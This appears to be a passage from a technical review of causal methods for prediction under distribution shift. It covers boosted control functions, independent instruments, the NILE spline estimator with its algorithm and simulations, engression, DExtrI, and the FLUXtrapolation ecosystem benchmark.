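Y  := X₁ + ξ_Y,   with E[ξ_Y | V₁, V₂] = V₁
```

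The regression gives X₁ + V₁. Since V₁ = X₁ − X₂ + V₂, this sum also equals 2X₁ − X₂ + V₂. The causal function could therefore be x₁ or 2x₁ − x₂, and the training data do not determine which.

The boosted control function adds to f whatever the covariates reveal about γ(V) in directions that A does not move. Here that direction is X₁ − X₂, which equals V₁ − V₂ whatever A does. If V₁ and V₂ are independent normal variables with variance one, the best prediction of V₁ from this difference is half of it, which gives

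```
x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂
```

If the analyst starts from the other candidate, 2x₁ − x₂, the best prediction of V₂ is −(x₁ − x₂)/2. Adding the two gives 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ again. The analyst can therefore find this function without knowing which candidate is causal.

It also predicts better than the causal function x₁. If we ignore any noise in Y that is unrelated to V, its risk is 1/2 for every distribution of A, while the risk of x₁ is 1. Ordinary least squares, trained when A has variance 1, has a lower risk of 1/3 on the training distribution, but its risk rises to 3 if the variance of A rises to 25.

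Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function minimises the worst-case risk under two conditions. First, functions in F that agree on the training data must also agree on the test data, much as in Assumption 2. Second, the shifts in A must be strong enough that, in the limit, only the directions that A does not move help to predict γ(V). With normal variables, this holds if A can have arbitrarily large variance. The data identify the function if, for instance, f and γ are differentiable and the values of (V, A) fill a convex region.

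They tried the boosted control function on 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods from the 1990 census, predicting the median house value from income, housing characteristics and temperature. Latitude and longitude served as A. They trained on some regions and tested on others, comparing the method with ordinary boosted trees. The boosted control function had lower test error in three of the splits, including the one that trained on the north and tested on the south. In the other splits, and on held-out data from the training regions, the two methods did about equally well. The result is encouraging, but they fitted f with half the learning rate used for the ordinary boosted trees, so stronger regularisation may explain part of the gain.

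### When a weaker condition picks the wrong function

Gnecco and colleagues call a predictor f⋄ invariant if its residual Y − f⋄(X) has the same distribution under every shift in A. Earlier methods checked weaker conditions on the training data. Some required the residual to have mean zero at each value of A, and others required only that it be uncorrelated with A. Gnecco and colleagues attribute the zero-correlation condition to work including the 2022 paper, and warn that weaker conditions can select a function that does not generalize.

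In the paper's Example 2, with the scale parameter set to 1, X := A + V and Y := V + U, where U and V are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The causal function is zero. In training, A is −1 or 1 with probability 5/12 each, and 0 otherwise. One predictor equals x − 1 for x between 0 and 2, equals x + 1 for x between −2 and 0, and is constant outside that range. When A is 1 or −1, this predictor equals V. When A is 0, it differs from V by 1 in either direction, but these errors average to zero.

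The predictor therefore meets both weaker conditions, and its training risk is 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the causal function. A method that picks the most predictive function meeting either condition will not pick the causal one. But if A moves to 3, the predictor always returns 1 and its risk rises to 5/3, while the causal function's risk stays at 2/3.

This is consistent with Propositions 4.3 and 4.4, which assume that f is identifiable. In the example, at least two functions meet the conditions, so the conditions do not identify f. The warning applies to anyone who uses such a condition without first checking Assumption 1.

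### What independent instruments add

The usual argument for an instrument, that A affects Y only through X, implies that A is independent of ξ_Y, not merely uncorrelated with it. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) uses this stronger condition. Its method, HSIC-X, searches for a function whose residuals are as independent of A as possible, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.

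Requiring the residuals to be independent of A identifies f whenever the moment condition does, and sometimes when it does not. In the model X := A·H + ε_X and Y := X + H + ε_Y, with independent standard normal noise, A changes the spread of X but not its mean, so every slope leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with A. Only slope 1 leaves residuals whose spread does not depend on A. Even an instrument with two values can identify some nonlinear functions this way. In data on 3,010 young men, with growing up near a college as the instrument, the independence condition gave a 95% interval of 0.097 to 0.208 for the effect of a year of education on log wages, compared with 0.050 to 0.273 from the standard method.

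If several functions leave independent residuals, a variant of HSIC-X searches for the most predictive of them. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the risk of any such function stays the same under shifts in A within the training support. The most predictive one is worst-case optimal if some shift is strong enough to remove the confounding from the covariates that A affects. The risk can change outside the support. If A never takes the value 0 in the example with uniform noise, the misleading predictor's residual is exactly U, which is independent of A in training, but the predictor still fails at A = 3.

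### When no function meets the definition

If the compatible models disagree too much, no function satisfies Definition 2.1, but the analyst may still have to predict. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) propose minimising the largest risk over all compatible models and all shifts. Definition 2.1 instead concerns how far a function's risk exceeds that of the best predictor for each model.

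Christiansen et al. work this out for linear models with additive shifts in X. The training data identify the causal coefficients only in directions in which X shifted between training environments. In the other directions the coefficients could be anything, so the largest risk is infinite unless the analyst bounds their overall size by some C. With this bound, once the shifts in new directions are large, the smallest achievable worst-case risk grows in proportion to their squared size, and the best predictor gives no weight to those directions.

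The hospital without an instrument is a simple case. Suppose the analyst knows only that one unit of dose changes the marker by at most 2, up or down, and that every dose may move by up to c. The largest risk of slope b is

```
c²(2 + |b|)² + 6 − 6b + 2b²
```

where the last three terms are the risk on the old records. For c = 0 the best slope is 1.5, as in ordinary regression. For c = 1 it is 1/3, and from about c = 1.22 it is zero, so the analyst should ignore the dose and predict the average marker level. This caution comes from the symmetric bound. Someone who knew that the drug never lowers the marker would choose a slope near 1 for large shifts.

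Kostin and colleagues tested the approach on gene-expression data, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from three others. The training data combined unperturbed cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test cells had the same gene knocked out, but the new predictor had the lower error when some of the test cells had a different gene knocked out.

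## Estimating the predictor with NILE

Even if the data determine the causal function f, an analyst must estimate it from a finite sample. Standard instrumental-variable regression does this when f is linear. Nonparametric versions can estimate a nonlinear f, but most do so only within the training range of X. Christiansen and colleagues designed NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) to estimate a nonlinear f and extrapolate it beyond that range.

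NILE applies when there is one covariate X and one instrument A, such as the dose and the ward's supply of the drug. The causal function f must be smooth inside some interval [a, b] and continue as a straight line on both sides, without a kink at a or b. The possible shifts must include at least one confounding-removing intervention, such as fixing the dose, because f is certain to be minimax only in that case. With several covariates, the same construction quickly takes too much computation, and boosted control functions are more practical.

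### Combining least squares with an instrument

The oldest ingredient is two-stage least squares, which chooses f so that A predicts as little as possible of the residuals Y − f(X). With enough data this gives the causal function, but in small samples the estimates can be very far from it. When there are exactly as many instruments as coefficients, the estimator has no finite mean. K-class estimators accept some bias in return for less variance by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary least squares loss and the two-stage loss. PULSE, a recent K-class estimator for linear models, uses a statistical test to set the weight.

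NILE carries this over to curves. It writes f inside [a, b] as a weighted sum of k B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of cubic pieces, and chooses the k weights to minimise

```
  Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²           least squares term
+ λ Σ (Pᵢ)²                 instrument term
+ γ ∫ f″(x)² dx             smoothness term
```

Here Pᵢ is the value that a smooth regression of the residuals on A predicts for record i. The smoothness term penalises curvature.

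To get enough conditions for k weights, NILE also applies k spline functions to A and uses each result as an instrument. This requires A to take many different values. If the ward's supply were only high or low, its transformations would provide at most two separate conditions, regardless of the number of splines.

With λ = 0, the instrument plays no part, and NILE is an ordinary smooth regression of Y on X with straight ends. As λ goes to infinity, it becomes a smoothed version of two-stage least squares. A linear example shows what happens in between. Let X := A + H + N_X and Y := X + H + N_Y, with independent standard normal variables on the right. Without the smoothness term, the slope that minimises the expected objective is

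```
1 + 1/(3 + λ)
```

This slope is 1.33 for λ = 0 and approaches the causal slope, 1, as λ grows. In linear models, NILE's objective is the anchor regression objective with parameter 1 + λ. But NILE is meant to estimate the causal function, so λ has to grow with the amount of data.

### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 of the paper takes the records of X, Y and A and proceeds as follows:

1. Set a and b to the smallest and largest recorded values of X.
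2. Construct k cubic B-splines for X and k for A, with evenly spaced knots.
3. Choose how smooth the regression on A should be, using ten-fold cross-validation of a prediction of Y from A.
4. Choose γ in the same way, using a prediction of Y from X.
5. Find the smallest λ for which the residuals pass a test against A at the 5% level.
6. Multiply γ by 1 + λ, because the first two terms of the objective together can now be up to 1 + λ times as large as the first alone.
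7. Minimise the objective, and continue the fitted curve from a and b along its tangents.

Step 5 follows PULSE. Among all the values of λ whose estimate the test does not reject as the causal function, NILE takes the one closest to ordinary regression. For the linear example, we can work out roughly which λ this is by using the PULSE test and ignoring sampling noise:

| Records | λ | Estimated slope |
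|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.18 |
| 2,000 | 13.6 | 1.06 |
| 20,000 | 48.5 | 1.02 |

With 200 records, the test cannot distinguish a slope of 1.18 from the causal slope, so NILE's estimate keeps some of the confounding bias. More records make the test stricter.

The PULSE test has little power when k is large, so NILE uses a different test by default. This test checks whether the residuals have mean zero at every value of A, and assumes their variance is constant. The true f satisfies both conditions because A is independent of ξ_Y. If no λ passes, the analyst can use two-stage least squares instead.

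However, a low λ can mean either that there is no confounding, in which case ordinary regression is right, or that the instrument A hardly affects X, so the test could not have detected confounding. An analyst should therefore check the instrument's strength before trusting the curve.

Step 7 continues the fitted curve in a straight line beyond the boundary b. If the curve has value 2 and slope 0.5 at b = 1, NILE predicts 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 at x = 3. If the true function instead has a second derivative of 2 beyond b, its value at x = 3 is 7, so the prediction is off by 4, which adds 16 to the squared error. Even if the true function is straight beyond b, an error of 0.1 in the slope becomes an error of 0.2 at x = 3 and 0.9 at x = 10. The slope at the boundary is also hard to estimate, because there are often few records near it and none beyond it.

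### What the consistency proof covers

By Proposition 5.1, NILE's worst-case risk converges in probability to the lowest achievable value as the number of records grows. The proposition assumes that f belongs to the chosen spline class, that the interventions keep E[X²] bounded, and that the transformed instruments are related to the splines of X closely enough to determine all k weights. It also assumes a test that eventually rejects every wrong function.

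The table above shows the main step of the proof. If there is confounding, any fixed λ leaves a bias, here 1/(3 + λ), which the test detects with enough data. The chosen λ therefore grows without limit, the instrument term dominates, and the estimate converges to f. Since all functions in the class extend linearly outside [a, b], convergence of the weights inside the interval also gives convergence outside it.

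The proof covers an idealised version of the method in which the interval, the splines and the smoothing penalties are fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm takes the interval and the penalties from the data. Christiansen and colleagues also left finite-sample rates to future work. A hospital with 200 records therefore can't use the theory to work out how far beyond its highest dose it can trust the line.

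### Simulations

For evidence at that sample size, the paper has only simulations. The main ones use

```
X := α_A A + α_H H + α_ε ε_X
Y := f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2ε_Y
```

where A, H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The squares of the three α's add up to 1, so X always has variance 1/3. Each dataset has 200 records, and NILE uses 50 spline functions. For each setting, Christiansen and colleagues drew 100 random causal functions, fitted the methods, and then computed the worst error when an intervention sets X to any fixed value in [−x, x], for x up to 2. No predictor can have a worst-case risk below the variance of the noise in Y, which is 0.13/3, or about 0.043.

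Christiansen et al. compared NILE with ordinary regression on the same linearly extended splines and with NPREGIV-1, an existing nonparametric instrumental-variable method. Without confounding, the average λ was 0.015 and NILE was indistinguishable from ordinary regression. As confounding increased, the average λ rose to 2.412 and then 5.136, and ordinary regression became increasingly biased. NPREGIV-1 was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but much worse under strong interventions, as expected of a method not designed to extrapolate.

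NILE extrapolated better when confounding was stronger. The authors suspect this is because of step 6, where a larger λ brings a larger smoothness penalty, which slightly reduces accuracy inside the range but makes the slope at its edge more stable. They have no proof of this, and it may be specific to the functions they simulated.

When A had no influence on X, NILE again coincided with ordinary regression. This avoids the large variance that most instrumental-variable estimators have with weak instruments, but does not remove the confounding bias. As the instrument became stronger, NILE clearly outperformed both alternatives for interventions outside the training range.

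A separate experiment compares NILE with other nonlinear instrumental-variable methods only within the observed range of X, so linear extrapolation plays no part in the result. It repeats a benchmark from the paper that introduced one of these methods, Kernel IV, with X between 0 and 1 and a causal function that is steep in the middle and flatter towards the ends. Over 40 simulated datasets per setting, NILE had a lower squared error than Kernel IV, Deep IV, Sieve IV and a second version of NPREGIV, especially in large samples. The competitors split the data between their two stages while NILE uses all of it at once, but NILE's error was still clearly lower when it received only half the records. This supports the combination of penalties and the PULSE-style λ.

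The extrapolation results are less impressive than they look, because the simulated functions are straight lines outside the central 90% of the training values. NILE assumes almost exactly this, whereas NPREGIV-1 does not. Christiansen et al. therefore ran a further simulation in which the functions curve outside this region, with the curvature on each side drawn at random between −κ and κ, for κ up to 4. Performance worsened as κ rose. With κ = 4, even a perfect tangent from the edge of the central region would have an average squared error of 1.33 one unit further out, about thirty times the noise.

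Linear continuation still helped at κ = 4, but the random curvature was as likely to be positive as negative, which makes a straight line the natural guess. Many real relationships bend in a known direction. If a drug's effect levels off at high doses, for example, a tangent from the last recorded dose will always overestimate the effect. The paper does not test NILE on real data, so it offers no evidence on how often linear continuation is reasonable.

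### Extrapolating from the spread of Y

A different assumption lets the data say something about f outside the training range. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, propose to model the noise as part of the input:

```
Y = g(X + η)     instead of     Y = g(X) + η
```

Here g is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, and η is independent of X. Suppose the marker depends on the absorbed dose, which can differ from the recorded dose by up to 2 milligrams. Some patients with a recorded dose of 10 milligrams then absorbed 12, and their marker levels contain information about g at 12. If the noise is instead added after g is applied, marker levels at a recorded dose of 10 contain information about g only at 10.

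To use this information, a method has to fit the whole distribution of Y at each x, because the average alone discards it. Engression trains a neural network g(x, ε) that turns random noise ε into simulated values of Y. It minimises

```
E[ |Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ |g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)| ]
```

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first part pulls simulated values towards the observed ones, and the second rewards spread. The expected loss is smallest when the simulated distribution matches the true one.

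Theorem 2 of the paper shows that if the noise is symmetric and lies between −η_max and η_max, and the training values reach up to x_max, the training distribution determines a nonlinear g up to x_max + η_max. More noise therefore allows further extrapolation. In the dose example, g is identifiable up to 12 milligrams. This is enough to determine the median of Y at a dose of 11, but not quite its mean, which also depends on g between 12 and 13. If the slope of g is at most 1 and η is uniform, two functions that fit the data equally well can imply means of Y at 11 that differ by 0.125. For least squares over the same class, the difference can be 1.

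This is consistent with the impossibility of unrestricted extrapolation. Shen and Meinshausen prove that when noise is added after g, the data do not limit the error outside their range, even for monotone functions. The gain comes from a stronger assumption about the noise, which can be partly checked, unlike NILE's linear extrapolation. If the assumption holds, Y should vary more where g is steep than where it is flat.

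In a quadratic example where the noise does enter after g and X takes only two values in training, engression converges to the straight line through the curve at those two points. This is close to what NILE would have assumed, and the engression paper considers it a useful fallback. In an example with real air-quality data, the models were trained on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's values to predict another pollutant. Engression predicted well for some distance beyond that quarter before drifting away, while the predictions of least-squares networks with the same architecture scattered widely.

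Engression cannot replace NILE when there is hidden confounding, because it assumes that η is independent of X. It would reproduce the regression slope of 3/2 on the hospital's original records. Its assumption that noise is added to X before g is applied also can't simply be built into the 2022 framework, which requires the noise to be added to f(X). The two forms of noise agree only when g is linear, in which case extrapolation is easy.

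### Unseen combinations

With several covariates, test data can be new even if each value appeared in training. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) extends engression to the case where each training record has only one active covariate, such as one drug, and the test records combine several. Suppose Y = exp(X₁ + X₂ + ε). With one drug at a time, the median of Y is the same as in the additive model exp(X₁) + exp(X₂) − 1, but at X₁ = X₂ = 1 the medians are 7.4 and 4.4. The spread of Y can distinguish the models because it grows with the dose of each drug in the first, while ordinary additive noise would keep it constant in the second.

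Their method, DExtrI, adds a separate curve for each covariate to interaction terms that contain noise. They prove that single-covariate data can determine the response to all combinations within the observed ranges. The proof requires demanding conditions on the form of the interactions, which their neural networks do not fully enforce.

The results on drug combinations are mixed. In a screen of 38 cancer drugs, DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression and 1.68 for a purely additive network. In a larger screen of 101 drugs, the additive network had the lowest error, 0.73, compared with 0.82 for DExtrI. These errors are in units of the variance of the single-drug responses, so none of the predictions is very accurate. On eight tasks about tuning neural networks, with 39 training records each, DExtrI had the lowest error of the five methods on seven tasks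 and the highest on the eighth. Whether noise helps with extrapolation evidently depends on the dataset.

### A test on ecosystem data

*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-authored, offers a harder test of extrapolation on real data. Towers measure how much carbon and water ecosystems exchange with the atmosphere, but most of the world has no tower, so researchers have to predict these flows from weather and satellite data. The benchmark contains hourly data from 207 sites between 2015 and 2022, with 13 covariates and three quantities to predict.

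There are three ways of splitting the data. The figures below are for evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soil release, with errors in hundredths of a millimetre per hour:

| Test data | Rise in error after adjusting for covariates | Lowest median error | Median error of linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sites, later years | 14% | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 40 random new sites | 8% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
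| The 40 hottest sites | 21% | 5.6 | 7.5 |

For the second column, Fries and colleagues reweighted the test records so that their covariates resembled those of the training records, then measured how much a fitted model's error still rose. The rise indicates that the relation between X and Y itself changed. They expect such changes because soil and undergrowth affect the flows but are not among the covariates.

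Boosted trees, a standard neural network and its CORAL variant, which aligns the distribution of features across sites, did about equally well. Other methods designed for distribution shift did not reliably help. Group DRO, which minimises the largest loss over groups of training data, had a median error close to that of the best methods on the first two splits. But on the hottest sites, which were hotter than the training sites, its weekly error at the 90th percentile of sites was 7.3, higher than the 6.6 of a constant prediction and the 3.9 of CORAL.

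The pilot study included neither NILE nor engression. The published version of NILE could not be used because it handles only one covariate. A version for 13 covariates would have a more basic problem, because the obvious candidate for A is the site, and sites differ in soil. A would then be related to the hidden confounder H, so it would not be a valid instrument. Moving to a new site would also change H, which the 2022 framework does not allow.
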